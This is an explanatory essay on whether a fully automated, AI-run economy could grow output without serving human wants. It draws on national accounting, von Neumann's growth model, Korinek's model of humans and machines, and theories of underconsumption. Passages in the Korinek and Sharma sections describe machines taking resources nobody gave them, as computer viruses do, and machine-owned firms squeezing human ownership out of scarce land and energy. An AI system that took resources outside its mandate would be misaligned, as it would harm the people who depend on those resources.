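# Could AI-run economies maximize output at the expense of what people want?

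## What output figures count and how production is tied to people's wants

Output is the value of what an economy produces. Welfare is how well people's lives go, by some stated standard. In an ordinary economy the two are linked because people earn money from production and spend it on things they want. The worry about an economy run by artificial intelligence (AI) is that this link could break, so that production, sales and investment keep rising while people get less of what they want. The extreme case is full automation, in which machines and software can do all the work of production and management without human labor.

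Scott Alexander's blog essay *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) illustrates the worry with two companies. One buys steel to make mining robots, and the other buys those robots to produce steel. In principle they could keep trading even if nobody else wanted steel or robots, though Alexander thought such a loop would form only by accident. It helps to know how the loop would appear in official statistics before asking whether it could happen.

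### A mine and a robot maker

Suppose an economy has only two firms, a mine and a robot maker, and no human customers. In a year, the mine digs up $100 worth of ore and sells all of it to the robot maker, which uses it up building $150 worth of robots. The robot maker pays the mine with $100 worth of these robots and keeps the other $50 worth for its own assembly line. Over the same year, old robots worth $90 wear out.

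Gross output is the value of all sales, including inputs that one firm sells to another. Here it is $250, the value of the ore plus the robots. (Statisticians value the robots that the maker keeps as if it had sold them to itself.) Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services produced in a period. It includes investment goods but not the inputs used up in making other things, so it excludes the ore and comes to $150. GDP also equals the sum of each firm's value added, which is its output minus the inputs it used up. The mine adds $100 and the robot maker adds $50.

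The robots count toward GDP and the ore does not because of how the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, classifies goods. According to the United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 edition, goods that firms use up in production within the accounting period are intermediate consumption, which GDP excludes. Machines and buildings that firms use for more than a year are fixed investment, which GDP includes. GDP also includes final consumption, the goods and services that households or the community use to satisfy their needs or wants, and this is the only one of the three definitions that refers to what people want.

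Net product is GDP minus the wearing out of capital, so in the example it is $60, which is also the amount by which the stock of robots grew. (The 2025 rules subtract the depletion of natural resources too, which would matter a good deal to a mine.)

Two variations of this case are useful for comparison. In the first, the loop only replaces the robots that wear out. In the second, families own both firms, take $60 in dividends and spend it on household robots.

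| | Loop that grows | Loop that stands still | Families buy the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output | $250 | $150 | $250 |
| Ore used up | $100 | $60 | $100 |
| GDP | $150 | $90 | $150 |
| of which consumption | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| of which investment | $150 | $90 | $90 |
| Robots worn out | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Net product | $60 | $0 | $60 |

The growing loop and the economy with family buyers have the same gross output, GDP and net product. They differ only in where the last $60 worth of robots went. A robot counts as investment if it goes to a mine and as consumption if it goes to a kitchen, but the headline figures are the same either way. One year of zero consumption doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since people may be putting off consumption to have more later. The loop is pointless only if that later consumption never happens.

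The loop that stands still has a GDP of $90 but adds nothing to anybody's wealth. Its GDP also depends on an accounting convention. If the robots lasted eleven months instead of several years, statisticians would class them as intermediate consumption, and GDP would fall from $90 to zero even though the same ore and robots were going round. Net product is zero either way, which is one reason to prefer net figures. The United Nations (2024) has identified growth in net product as the "conceptually preferred" measure of economic growth, for use alongside GDP.

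Gross output has the opposite weakness. If the robot maker split into a parts firm and an assembly firm, and the parts firm sold $130 worth of parts to the assembly firm, gross output would rise from $250 to $380 even though no more robots were made. Still, it is the official measure closest to what people mean by an economy's "throughput." The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) describes it as reflecting the full value of the supply chain, including business-to-business spending.

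Actual US figures for gross output, GDP and net product also differ widely. Private industries had gross output of $47.8 trillion at an annual rate in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Gross Output by Industry* (2026), a data series from the St. Louis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. Government added another $5.8 trillion, according to the companion St. Louis Fed series. GDP for 2025 was $30.8 trillion in the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product* series, so gross output was roughly 1.7 times GDP. Subtracting wear and tear from GDP makes a smaller difference. Net product was $24.5 trillion in 2024, about a sixth below that year's GDP of $29.3 trillion, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Net domestic product* (2025).

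The US economy doesn't look much like the mine and the robot maker yet. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic activity, Wiseman (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter*. But investment can lead growth for a while. When GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the government's release, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) reprinted, listed investment first among the contributors, ahead of consumer spending.

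### The circular flow of income

Every dollar of value added is also a dollar of somebody's income. Economists call the movement of income from production to spending and back the circular flow of income, and the national accounts record each stage. Firms pay out part of the income as wages, interest, rent and dividends, and keep the rest. Governments tax some of it and pass it on as benefits or spend it on public services. Households spend what reaches them on consumption or save it, and their saving, along with what firms keep, pays for investment. Household spending returns to firms as revenue, and the cycle starts again.

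Two things tie production to people today. People receive income from work and from property they own, and firms need revenue, so they make what people spend money on. If families want more kitchen robots, the price rises, making kitchen robots becomes more profitable, and the robot maker shifts its assembly line to them and bids more for ore. The mine's sales therefore depend on what families want, even though it doesn't deal with them directly.

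Alexander's essay uses a company that makes batteries for electric cars to show how many human purposes one firm can serve. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time with an algorithm, a robot or an automated fund, until the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each replacement makes the company more profitable but also removes a link between its production and what people want.

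Automation does not immediately end every link between production and people. A firm that replaces its workers stops paying wages, but its profits still belong to its owners. In the national accounts, only households and legal entities such as corporations and governments can own things and owe money. A robot is neither, so it could buy things only through a company, and today that company has shareholders. In the growing loop above, human shareholders would be $60 richer on paper at the end of the year, even though they had consumed nothing. Whether they could ever turn that $60 into something they want depends on ownership and control, which GDP does not measure.

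### What a market economy can promise

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' choices decide what firms produce. People often also use the phrase to mean that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. Someone can accept the first idea as a description of markets and reject the second.

The strongest formal support for consumer sovereignty is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in the early 1950s. In words: if markets are competitive and complete, the outcome they settle on is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of goods and production could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. The conditions matter as much as the conclusion:

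- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, so no one has market power.
- There is a market for everything that people care about.
- People know what they are buying and choose what they prefer.
- There are no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on outsiders, such as pollution.
- People are never completely satisfied. However much they have, some small change would please them more.

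To prove this, suppose another arrangement made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because anybody who could be just as happy for less money would have spent the difference on something better. So the new arrangement is worth more in total at market prices than the old one. But firms were already maximizing profit, so they had already picked the most valuable production possible at those prices, and the economy cannot produce the new arrangement.

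The theorem is proven, so anyone who says that a market economy will produce the wrong things needs to say which of the theorem's conditions fails. There are many candidates. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that markets are generally inefficient when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, which is true of most actual economies. The theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources have a finite value, and that can fail in models where one generation follows another without end.

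Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency, and an economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient. Markets weight people's wants by how much they can spend. If one family has $5,000 to spend on a boat and another has $5 to spend on medicine that costs $50, firms respond correctly to demand by building the boat. This matters a great deal if automation takes away the wages that give most people their purchasing power. The proof also doesn't require consumers to be human. An automated company with money and a fixed goal would fit the mathematics as well as a person does.

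### Three senses of "what people want"

The claim that an economy fails to give people what they want depends on what "want" means, and there are at least three candidates.

One measure of what people want is what they buy. The welfare theorem uses this standard, and Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* describes the usual defense of it, which is to ask who could judge individuals' needs and desires better than the individuals themselves. Purchases also have the advantage of leaving records, but they show only what people chose from what was on sale, given the prices and their incomes.

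Another sign of what people want is what they say they prefer, in surveys or in conversation. People can state a preference for things that no shop sells, such as cleaner air or a shorter working week. But stating a preference doesn't commit them to anything, and people who say they would pay for something often haven't thought about what they would give up.

The last is what people would endorse if they had good information and time to think. It is probably closest to what most people mean by a good life, but it is the hardest to observe.

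A man might order takeout every night and tell his friends that he wants to cook more. If he thought about it properly, he might decide that he doesn't care much about cooking and just wants to get home before eight. An economy that delivers better takeout every year does well by the standard of what he buys, but it doesn't give him what he would want on reflection.

Economists can estimate how much people benefit from a purchase using consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay. If Ann would pay $10 for a map and it costs her $3, her surplus is $7. If the price then drops to $1, spending on her map falls by $2 and her surplus rises by $2, so sales and benefits move in opposite directions. But willingness to pay still depends on what people buy and how much money they have, so this measure has the same limits as the first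 standard and doesn't help with the case of the man and his takeout.

### Six different claims

The claim that an AI-run economy might maximize output at the expense of what people want can mean at least six different things. Each needs different evidence, and some are much more plausible than others.

- **Unsold output.** Automated firms produce more than anyone will buy, because people without wages can't afford it or because people with money would rather save. The robot maker builds $150 worth of robots, sells $90 worth and has to cut back.
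- **Output bought by machines.** Automated firms become one another's customers, and production keeps growing with little or nothing passing to people.
- **Too much investment.** People own the economy, but so much goes into new machines that they could consume more, now and later, if they invested less.
- **Poor targets.** Managers, human or AI, pursue a number that stands in for something useful. A manager whose only instruction is to ship as many robots as possible ships a lot of flimsy robots.
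- **Purchases that do not satisfy.** People buy what firms make, and it does them little good by their own reflective standards.
- **Too little leisure.** People get more goods when they would have preferred more free time. The welfare theorem can treat leisure as one more good, so this claim needs some reason why people can't choose their own hours.

Several of these claims can be true together. For example, an AI manager with a poor target might well invest too much. But the same output can't both go unsold and be bought by machines. Unsold output has no buyer at a price that keeps it in production, while output bought by machines has a buyer that isn't human. There is demand for the robots as long as the mine pays for them, and the loop stops if nobody does.

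The national accounts blur this a little, because statisticians count unsold goods as an addition to inventories, which are part of investment. In the year they are built, $60 worth of unsold robots therefore raises GDP by as much as $60 worth sold to a mine. The difference shows up later, when a firm with a full warehouse cuts production and a firm with a repeat customer expands. A general shortage of aggregate demand (total planned spending on final goods and services) therefore makes an economy shrink or stall, whereas machines buying from machines would make it grow without people. Both problems could occur in different markets of the same economy, with bread going unsold while robots sell out.

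## Whether production can keep growing with no human buyers

The idea of an economy that produces only to produce more comes from Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, a Ukrainian economist writing around 1900. Joseph Schumpeter and John Maynard Keynes later hailed him as a pioneer of business-cycle theory, according to Burlamaqui (2025) in *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*. Tugan-Baranovsky asked readers to imagine that machines had replaced every worker except one, who kept all the machines running. The machines would make new machines and some consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists preferred to accumulate, they could cut back on consumer goods. Coal and iron would then go into producing more coal and iron, on a larger scale each year, until the minerals ran out.

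Tugan-Baranovsky argued against underconsumption, the theory that slumps arise because consumers cannot or will not buy what firms produce. When a machine replaces a worker, he reasoned, demand for bread falls, but greater demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil offsets the loss. Every new product also gives its seller the means to buy something else. He concluded that if industries expand in the right proportions, firms will sell everything they produce, even while total consumption falls. He blamed slumps on industries expanding in the wrong proportions. His proof was a set of numerical tables adapted from Karl Marx, who had divided the economy into one department that makes means of production and another that makes consumer goods. He admitted that his conclusion might look like "utter nonsense" but insisted that it was true.

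### What is left of the early objections

Other Marxists strongly objected to this theory. Some of their objections depended on there being human workers and would not apply under full automation, but the rest are as strong now as they were then.

Tugan-Baranovsky had pointed out that in every industrial country, mining and machine-making were growing faster than the industries that served consumers. Karl Kautsky, a leading theorist of German socialism, offered an explanation that Luxemburg quotes at length in *The Accumulation of Capital*. A peasant household used to grow flax and turn it into linen with its own tools. By 1900, hundreds of enterprises might help make one shirt, because somebody had to produce the raw cotton, the rails and the steam engines that brought the cotton to port. Most of these enterprises sold only to other enterprises, but somebody still wore the shirt. This objection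 doesn't depend on workers. It is a good reason not to treat growth in sales between businesses, or in gross output, as evidence that production no longer serves consumption. But it describes production in 1900 and doesn't rule out a future loop in which businesses sell only to each other.

Nikolai Bukharin, a Soviet leader and economist, went further and argued that the loop made no economic sense. In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), he described production as a chain of stages that ends in consumption. Mines supply foundries, foundries supply machine shops, and machine shops supply textile mills, which make linen. If the early stages expand, sooner or later much more linen reaches the market, and if nobody buys it, the whole chain collapses. He added that producing more coal and oil for the machines would take more workers, who would buy more consumer goods.

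The argument about workers fails under full automation, and the argument about the chain depends on what the machines can do. A boom in looms needs buyers for cloth because looms can only make cloth, but building robots that can mine ore or assemble other robots doesn't commit anyone to making consumer goods. Bukharin conceded the main point when he wrote that a general glut would be impossible if coal and iron served only each other, because too much iron would just mean too little coal. He objected that such production would be pointless because it had nothing to do with human needs.

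Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born revolutionary and economist, had made a similar complaint in 1913. She described the coal industry expanding to serve the iron industry, which expands to serve the machine industry, and so on, and asked who the new consumers were that all this was for. Her objection is hard to rebut as an argument that this loop is pointless, but it shows that the loop is impossible only if production needs a human purpose to continue, which is the point in dispute.

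She also objected to Tugan-Baranovsky's method. She said his tables worked, but that sums on paper can be continued indefinitely, and he had treated them as proof of what real economies do. This objection applies just as much to a fully automated economy.

The QuantEcon lecture notes *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* call a group of goods independent if producers can make every good in the group without using any good from outside it. Coal and iron were not independent in 1900. Miners needed bread, boots and other goods to stay alive, so those goods were in effect inputs to coal. Full automation removes those inputs. A group of machine-making industries can then expand at its own rate whatever happens to the rest of the economy, even if bread production still depends on its robots.

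An independent group could still sell robots to families, but it could survive without doing so. It therefore isn't necessarily a closed production loop, which is a group of producers that trade only with one another, with nothing passing to people.

### Von Neumann's model, with one robot

The mathematician John von Neumann supplied the theory that Tugan-Baranovsky's tables lacked. He presented it at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as Neumann (1945), *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. In his model, industries use one another's products to make goods, possibly in circles. Doubling all the inputs to a process doubles its output, and natural resources and labor are unlimited. Workers consume the necessities of life, which the model treats as one more input to production, and owners reinvest everything else. Peskin (2019) observes in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price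 Equilibrium* that the model doesn't distinguish between producers and consumers.

In the smallest possible case, there are no workers. A robot mines 3 tonnes of metal in a year and then wears out. It takes 2 tonnes of metal to make a new robot, which is ready the following year. One robot therefore becomes 3 tonnes of metal after one year and 1.5 robots after two. If the economy grows by the same factor *a* every year, then *a* × *a* = 1.5, so *a* is about 1.225, or growth of about 22.5% a year.

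To grow steadily, the economy needs about 2.45 tonnes of metal for every robot. If it starts with 100 robots and 245 tonnes, then a year later the robots have mined 300 tonnes, and the old metal has become about 122 new robots. After another year, there are 150 robots and 367 tonnes. Production has risen by half in two years without anyone consuming anything.

Prices can also settle without human buyers. Suppose a robot costs *P* tonnes of metal. An investor who buys one gets 3 tonnes back after a year, so the money grows by a factor of 3/*P*. An investor who buys 2 tonnes of metal and builds a robot gets something worth *P*, so the money grows by a factor of *P*/2. If one investment paid better, investors would choose it, and the price would move until the two returns were equal. That happens when *P* is about 2.45 tonnes and both investments return 22.5%.

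Tugan-Baranovsky had accepted the theory that capital goods get their value from the consumer goods they help to make. Bukharin also challenged him to explain what coal and iron would be worth if they never turned into anything useful. In von Neumann's model they still have a price, because producers need each to make the other. The robot is worth 2.45 tonnes of metal even if no person wants either.

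Now suppose people join the economy and take the same share of the robots and of the metal each year for their own use, while firms reinvest the rest. The growth factor is then 1.225 times the share reinvested.

| Share of output people take | Share of owners' income this uses up | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 27% | 16.4% |
| 10% | 54% | 10.2% |
| 15% | 82% | 4.1% |
| 18.4% | 100% | 0% |

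Most of each year's output only replaces the robots and metal that the economy used up making it, so a modest share of output is a large share of income. People can take about 18% of output indefinitely, but then the economy doesn't grow. If they take more, it shrinks. In the model, the economy can keep going without human buyers, and their consumption slows its growth.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited resources. A single robot and its descendants, growing at 22.5% a year, would be mining about 2 billion tonnes a year after a century. After roughly 240 years, they would need to mine the mass of the Earth every year. Tugan-Baranovsky's version of the loop stopped when the minerals ran out, and any real loop would slow down long before that.

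Full automation is also a strong assumption, but economists now routinely model it. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which artificial general intelligence can do all economically valuable work using computing power. In his model, AI eventually takes over every task that growth depends on, and growth then comes from expanding computing power. People may still do some inessential work, but labor's share of GDP falls toward zero. This result concerns who produces goods and services, and doesn't imply that people stop buying them.

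Even fifty years without consumption wouldn't show that an economy is pointless. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes a family of results called turnpike theorems, which show that the best paths to a distant goal nearly coincide with the path of fastest growth. They are named after the highway that a driver uses for most of a long trip, even when neither end of the trip is on it. A planner who wanted to give people an enormous feast in a hundred years might therefore run something very like the robot loop for most of the century.

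### Humans and machines as rival uses of output

Von Neumann's model has no land and treats people as an input. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, put both humans and machines into the same framework, with a limited resource for them to compete over. In Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, an entity of either kind absorbs some output in order to maintain itself, improve or multiply, and supplies some labor in return. Ordinary economics calls what humans absorb consumption and what machines absorb investment. Korinek drops that distinction and writes

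*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*).

The left side is the output that humans and machines absorb. The right side is total output *Y*, which depends on human labor *L*ₕ, machine labor *L*ₘ, the productivity of each (*A*ₕ and *A*ₘ), and a resource *T* in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The numbers of humans and machines rise or fall depending partly on how much output each group absorbs.

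Korinek plots every combination of human and machine populations that the economy could sustain, and calls the edge of this set the absorption frontier. When machines are unproductive, the two populations compete, and more machines mean fewer people. When machines are productive enough, they can produce more than they absorb, and over some range more machines can support more people. But the frontier also has an end with machines and no humans, and Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible."

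Machines don't need to be conscious or enjoy what they absorb for this to happen. Computer viruses already absorb electricity and processor time that nobody meant to give them, and Korinek uses them as an example of how machines could get resources outside the market. Inside the market, the outcome depends on how much wealth machines start with and how fast they accumulate more. Machines that are more productive or more patient than people could accumulate it faster.

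If metal were unlimited, the robot loop needn't hurt anybody, since people could have their own robots and ignore it. Korinek identifies the danger to humans as scarcity of resources that can't be reproduced. If machine-run companies can get more value from an acre or a kilowatt-hour than a family can afford to pay, the price rises above what the family can afford, even though the economy is producing more than ever.

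He also notes that growth could look very different depending on whose purchases statisticians track. The goods and services people buy take more human labor to produce than those machines buy, so as automation advances, machine purchases get cheaper faster. The economy would therefore seem to be growing quickly and paying high real interest rates when measured in machine purchases, but growing more slowly when measured in what people buy.

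### Why spending shrinks the human share

In the robot example, the growth rate and the rate of return were both 22.5%. Von Neumann proved that the two are always equal in his model. The main step is to value a year's output in two ways. Suppose this year's inputs are worth *V* at market prices. Firms reinvest all their output and every quantity grows by the factor *a*, so the output is worth *aV*. (Any good left over in surplus has a price of zero and doesn't affect the total.) Competition also makes every process in use earn exactly the market rate of return, so if money grows by the factor *b* each year, the same output must be worth *bV*. Therefore *a* = *b*.

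Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026) argues that at maximal growth, the human ownership share, the fraction of productive wealth whose returns belong to people, falls if people spend any of their wealth. Wealth keeps up with the economy only if it earns the full rate of return and all of that return is reinvested. People who spend some of their wealth can still get richer, but more slowly than the economy grows.

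Suppose people own half of the robot economy, and companies with no human owners hold the other half. The companies reinvest everything, while people spend 2% of their wealth each year. Human wealth then shrinks by 2% a year relative to company wealth. After 35 years the human share has fallen from half to about a third, and after a century it is about 12%.

People's wealth in this example still grows by about 20% a year, so after 35 years they have roughly 600 times as much and can spend 600 times as much metal. Their falling share matters mainly for things whose supply doesn't grow. If land, energy or political influence goes to whoever can pay most for it, people can buy less of it with a third of the wealth than they could with half.

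Sharma's result also needs somebody else to own the rest. If people own everything, their share stays at 100% however much they spend, and the economy just grows more slowly. Strictly speaking, growth is then no longer maximal. The economist Michio Morishima worked out this case in 1960. As HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* sets it out, the growth rate equals the rate of return multiplied by the share of profits that owners save. In the table above, people who take 10% of output are saving about 46% of their income, and 46% of 22.5% is the 10.2% growth in the last column. (The equality of the two rates also appears in the golden rule of saving, which is about how much investment gives people the most to consume.)

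A thrifty family gains on a spendthrift one by the same arithmetic. But heirs, taxes and expensive tastes tend to interrupt its gains sooner or later, and a company that wants nothing might have none of them.

In his essay on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated fund to support mathematical research, so that 0.1% of the preferences guiding the economy are nonhuman. He thought this would be mostly harmless because the fund could only be as powerful as the money it held. But the fund's share could grow. If it reinvested everything instead of paying mathematicians, earned the same return as everybody else, and people spent 2% of their wealth each year, it would own half of the economy after about 340 years. If they spent 5%, it would take about 135 years. That is a long time, and a government that noticed could tax the fund, but a small starting share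 alone is not much protection.

People could also lose wealth through trade. A June 2026 discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell covered a future in which people mostly sell each other services that they prefer to get from a human, such as coffee from a barista. They would still buy some automated goods, but machines have no preference for human service, so wealth would flow to the machine economy and little would come back. This depends on people not owning the machine economy, because if they did, its profits would return to them as dividends. Imas warned against putting much weight on individual economists' forecasts about such things.

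### Why possible does not mean likely

Von Neumann and Korinek show that production can keep growing without human buyers, at least until it reaches natural limits. Neither shows that anyone would build such an economy or that one would emerge from today's economy.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki (1971) thought this was where Tugan-Baranovsky had gone wrong. He agreed that there is nothing absurd about producing coal and steel to produce more coal and steel, if it makes a profit, and even considered this idea Tugan-Baranovsky's lasting contribution. But he thought Tugan-Baranovsky had mistaken a possible use of output for the actual one. Capitalists could reinvest their whole surplus if they decided to together, but Kalecki wrote that they "do not invest as a class", because each firm decides for itself whether another factory will be profitable.

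Kalecki gave an example of how steady growth can break down. Suppose an economy's stock of equipment grows by 4% a year and another 3% wears out, so firms have to invest 7% of the stock each year. They do this as long as sales keep rising. If for some reason they invest only 6%, investment falls by a seventh. The makers of machines sell less and cut back, their workers spend less, and firms then want to invest even less than 6%. Nothing in the economy brings growth back to 4%. Kalecki concluded that steady growth needs some outside stimulus, such as new technology that gives firms a reason to build ahead of demand.

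Full automation would replace the workers but wouldn't solve this problem. If the mine expects the robot maker to order less metal, it will buy fewer robots, and the robot maker will then need less metal. But AI might supply a long run of new technology, which is the kind of stimulus Kalecki was looking for. And if one company or government controlled most of the machines, it could decide on investment for the whole economy at once, which Kalecki said capitalists can't do.

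A production loop without human buyers must also pay for its own expansion. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a model from October 2026, treats as separate questions whether automation is technically possible, whether it can finance its own expansion, and what economic role human labor has. Robots could therefore be capable of every job while their owners still depended on workers' savings to build more of them.

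Alexander argued from history that closed loops would arise only by accident. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every firm serves human demand directly or indirectly. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would have no reason to. Alexander's example of an accidental loop was two bidding algorithms that reacted to each other and drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This is a good example of automated systems doing something nobody wanted, but the algorithms produced only a price, while a production loop would have to deliver steel and robots year after year.

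He was more worried about drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine could end up doing something no human wants. This seems more plausible than a sudden accident, though every layer still has to sell to the next, and a firm whose customers stop paying will soon fail. Drift is most dangerous where the customer is also automated and nobody checks what it buys.

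The economist Robert Murphy gave a different reply in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), posted on Consulting by RPM. Alexander's two companies need iron ore, and Murphy pointed out that the example works only if nobody owns the ore or one of the companies does. If people own it, the robots can't multiply without the owners' approval. Murphy is right about that, but approval is easy to get. An owner who sells ore to the highest bidder has approved the loop, whatever the bidder does with the ore, and may spend the money on things people make or do for each other. The loop isn't quite closed, because people are paid for the ore, but most of the loop's output could still go to machines.

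Competition might favor such loops even if nobody chose them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that in an economy without humans, the only demand would be firms' own investment. This investment would serve no purpose, but it would persist because selection favors the firms that grow fastest. In the robot example, a firm that gives people 10% of its output grows at 10.2% a year, and a rival that gives them nothing grows at 22.5%. If the two start at the same size and the rival's owners are willing to go unpaid for 20 years, the rival ends up about eight times as big.

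## Whether automation would leave too little demand: underconsumption and secular stagnation

In the robot loop, machines buy whatever machines make, so there are always buyers. A more common worry is that an automated economy would have none. In 1819 the Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi imagined the king of England living alone on the island, turning a crank to make automatons do all of England's work. Sismondi was mocking David Ricardo, who had argued that a country's net income matters more than the number of people living there. But his example also raises the question of who would buy what the automatons made.

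### The underconsumption argument

Sismondi, Thomas Malthus and the English economist John Hobson thought an economy could produce more than people would buy. Their theories differ, but they share an argument with four premises.

1. Wages can buy only part of what workers produce. The rest of the income goes to owners.
2. Owners save much of their income, because they already have most of what they want.
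3. Firms use these savings to buy machines, which turn out even more consumer goods.
4. Spending on consumer goods doesn't keep up, so goods pile up unsold, firms cut back and workers lose their jobs.

Sismondi argued that competition pushes employers to hold down wages and install machinery, so output grows faster than the incomes of the people who might buy it. Malthus worried more about saving, and defended landlords who spent freely on servants and luxuries because somebody had to buy the surplus. Hobson, writing with the businessman A. F. Mummery in 1889, blamed inequality. He argued that rich people save without really deciding to, because they receive more than they can comfortably spend, and he wanted taxes on the rich and higher wages to correct this.

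Full automation makes the first premise as strong as possible, since no spending would come from wages. The weak point is the step from the third premise to the fourth, because buying a machine is also spending and pays the people who make it. A slump follows only if firms stop buying machines, and Tugan-Baranovsky replied to Hobson that they need not stop.

### Say's law and Keynes's reply

The classic reply to underconsumption is Say's law, set out by the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say in 1803 and usually shortened to "supply creates its own demand." Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, illustrates it with Joe, who makes shoes for Sally because he wants the pizza she makes. His supply of shoes is therefore also his demand for pizza. If there are too many shoes, there is too little pizza and Joe should switch trades, but there can't be too much of everything at once.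 Saving doesn't change this, because if Joe lends his earnings to Sally and she buys an oven, he has only passed his demand to her.

This works perfectly under barter. But with money, Joe can sell his shoes and keep the cash. If everybody tries to build up cash at once, everybody is trying to sell and nobody is trying to buy.

John Maynard Keynes made insufficient demand the center of his *General Theory* in 1936. Suppose an economy can produce $100 worth of goods, people save a fifth of their income, and firms want to buy only $15 worth of new machines. At full output, people would save $20 and spend $80, and firms would spend $15, leaving $5 worth of goods unsold. Firms would then cut production, which would lower incomes and consumption. This $5 gap between saving and investment would end up reducing output by $25, because saving falls to $15 only when income falls to $75.

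In the national accounts, saving always equals investment, partly because unsold goods count as investment. The gap Keynes described is between what people plan to save and what firms plan to invest, and a fall in income closes it.

Earlier economists expected the interest rate to close the gap between saving and investment first. If savers offer more than firms want to borrow, loans get cheaper until firms want the money. Keynes objected that interest rates also depend on how much cash people want to hold, and that a firm expecting poor sales won't build a factory just because the loan is cheap. Today a central bank can push rates down, but not far below zero, because people would withdraw their money and hold cash.

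Keynes agreed with Hobson that an economy can have too little demand, but disagreed about why. Weak consumption causes a slump only if investment, government spending and exports don't make up for it.

### Secular stagnation

Keynes's slump could be temporary. Secular stagnation is the theory that it can last, because people want to save more than firms want to invest at any interest rate the economy can reach. ("Secular" here means long-term.)

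The economist Alvin Hansen proposed the idea of secular stagnation in a lecture in December 1938, when nearly a fifth of American workers were unemployed. Hansen thought that investment had depended on a growing population, new territory and inventions that needed a lot of equipment. The first two were fading, and he doubted that the third could make up for them. He expected "sick recoveries which die in their infancy." Instead the United States had a war, a baby boom and three decades of rapid growth, during which families bought houses and cars and governments spent far more than before 1940. Hansen's forecast was wrong, but these events didn't refute his mechanism, because the population growth he thought was over had come back.

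Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in November 2013, when interest rates had been near zero for almost five years and the recovery was still weak. He pointed out that even the housing bubble before 2008 hadn't produced much inflation or overheating, as if the economy had needed a bubble just to reach normal output.

Gauti Eggertsson and Neil Mehrotra then built a formal model of how stagnation could be permanent. In their economy, young people borrow, middle-aged people save for retirement, and old people spend what they saved. If lenders become stricter, the young borrow less and the interest rate falls. A generation later, they reach middle age owing less, so they can save more, and the rate falls again. Slower population growth also lowers the rate by leaving fewer borrowers for each saver. The interest rate that would keep everyone employed, called the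 natural rate, can then stay negative forever. If inflation is low, the central bank can't cut rates that far, and output stays below what the economy could produce.

Events since 2022 have weakened the case for secular stagnation. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, and the economy kept growing, which would be unlikely if demand fell short at every positive interest rate. Summers himself said in 2023 that the low-rate era probably wouldn't return, while Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought it would. The AI investment boom is another reason to doubt stagnation for now, because building data centers absorbs a lot of saving.

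High interest rates while firms are investing in AI may not be a reason to doubt that stagnation will follow. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which AI first raises the natural rate of interest, while firms are buying new equipment, and then lowers it below where it started, because less of the country's income goes to workers, who spend most of what they earn.

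### "Ghost GDP"

The underconsumption argument reached a mass audience in February 2026 through Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by the investment analyst James van Geelen and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and wrote it as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, companies replace white-collar workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. The displaced workers spend less, and companies with falling sales cut more jobs. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, unemployment in the memo is 10.2%, the S&P 500 stock index is down 38%, and formerly well-paid borrowers are defaulting on their mortgages.

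Van Geelen and Shah called the result "Ghost GDP," which they defined as output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Brady 2026, *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*).

Automation can't leave an economy with too little income to buy what it produces, because every dollar of output is somebody's income. If a data center does the work of 10,000 office workers, the customers' payments go to its owners, lenders, suppliers and remaining staff. Whether demand falls short depends on who receives the money and how they spend it. If an owner buys existing shares, the cash passes to the seller, and it supports production only when the seller or someone further along the chain buys a newly made good or service.

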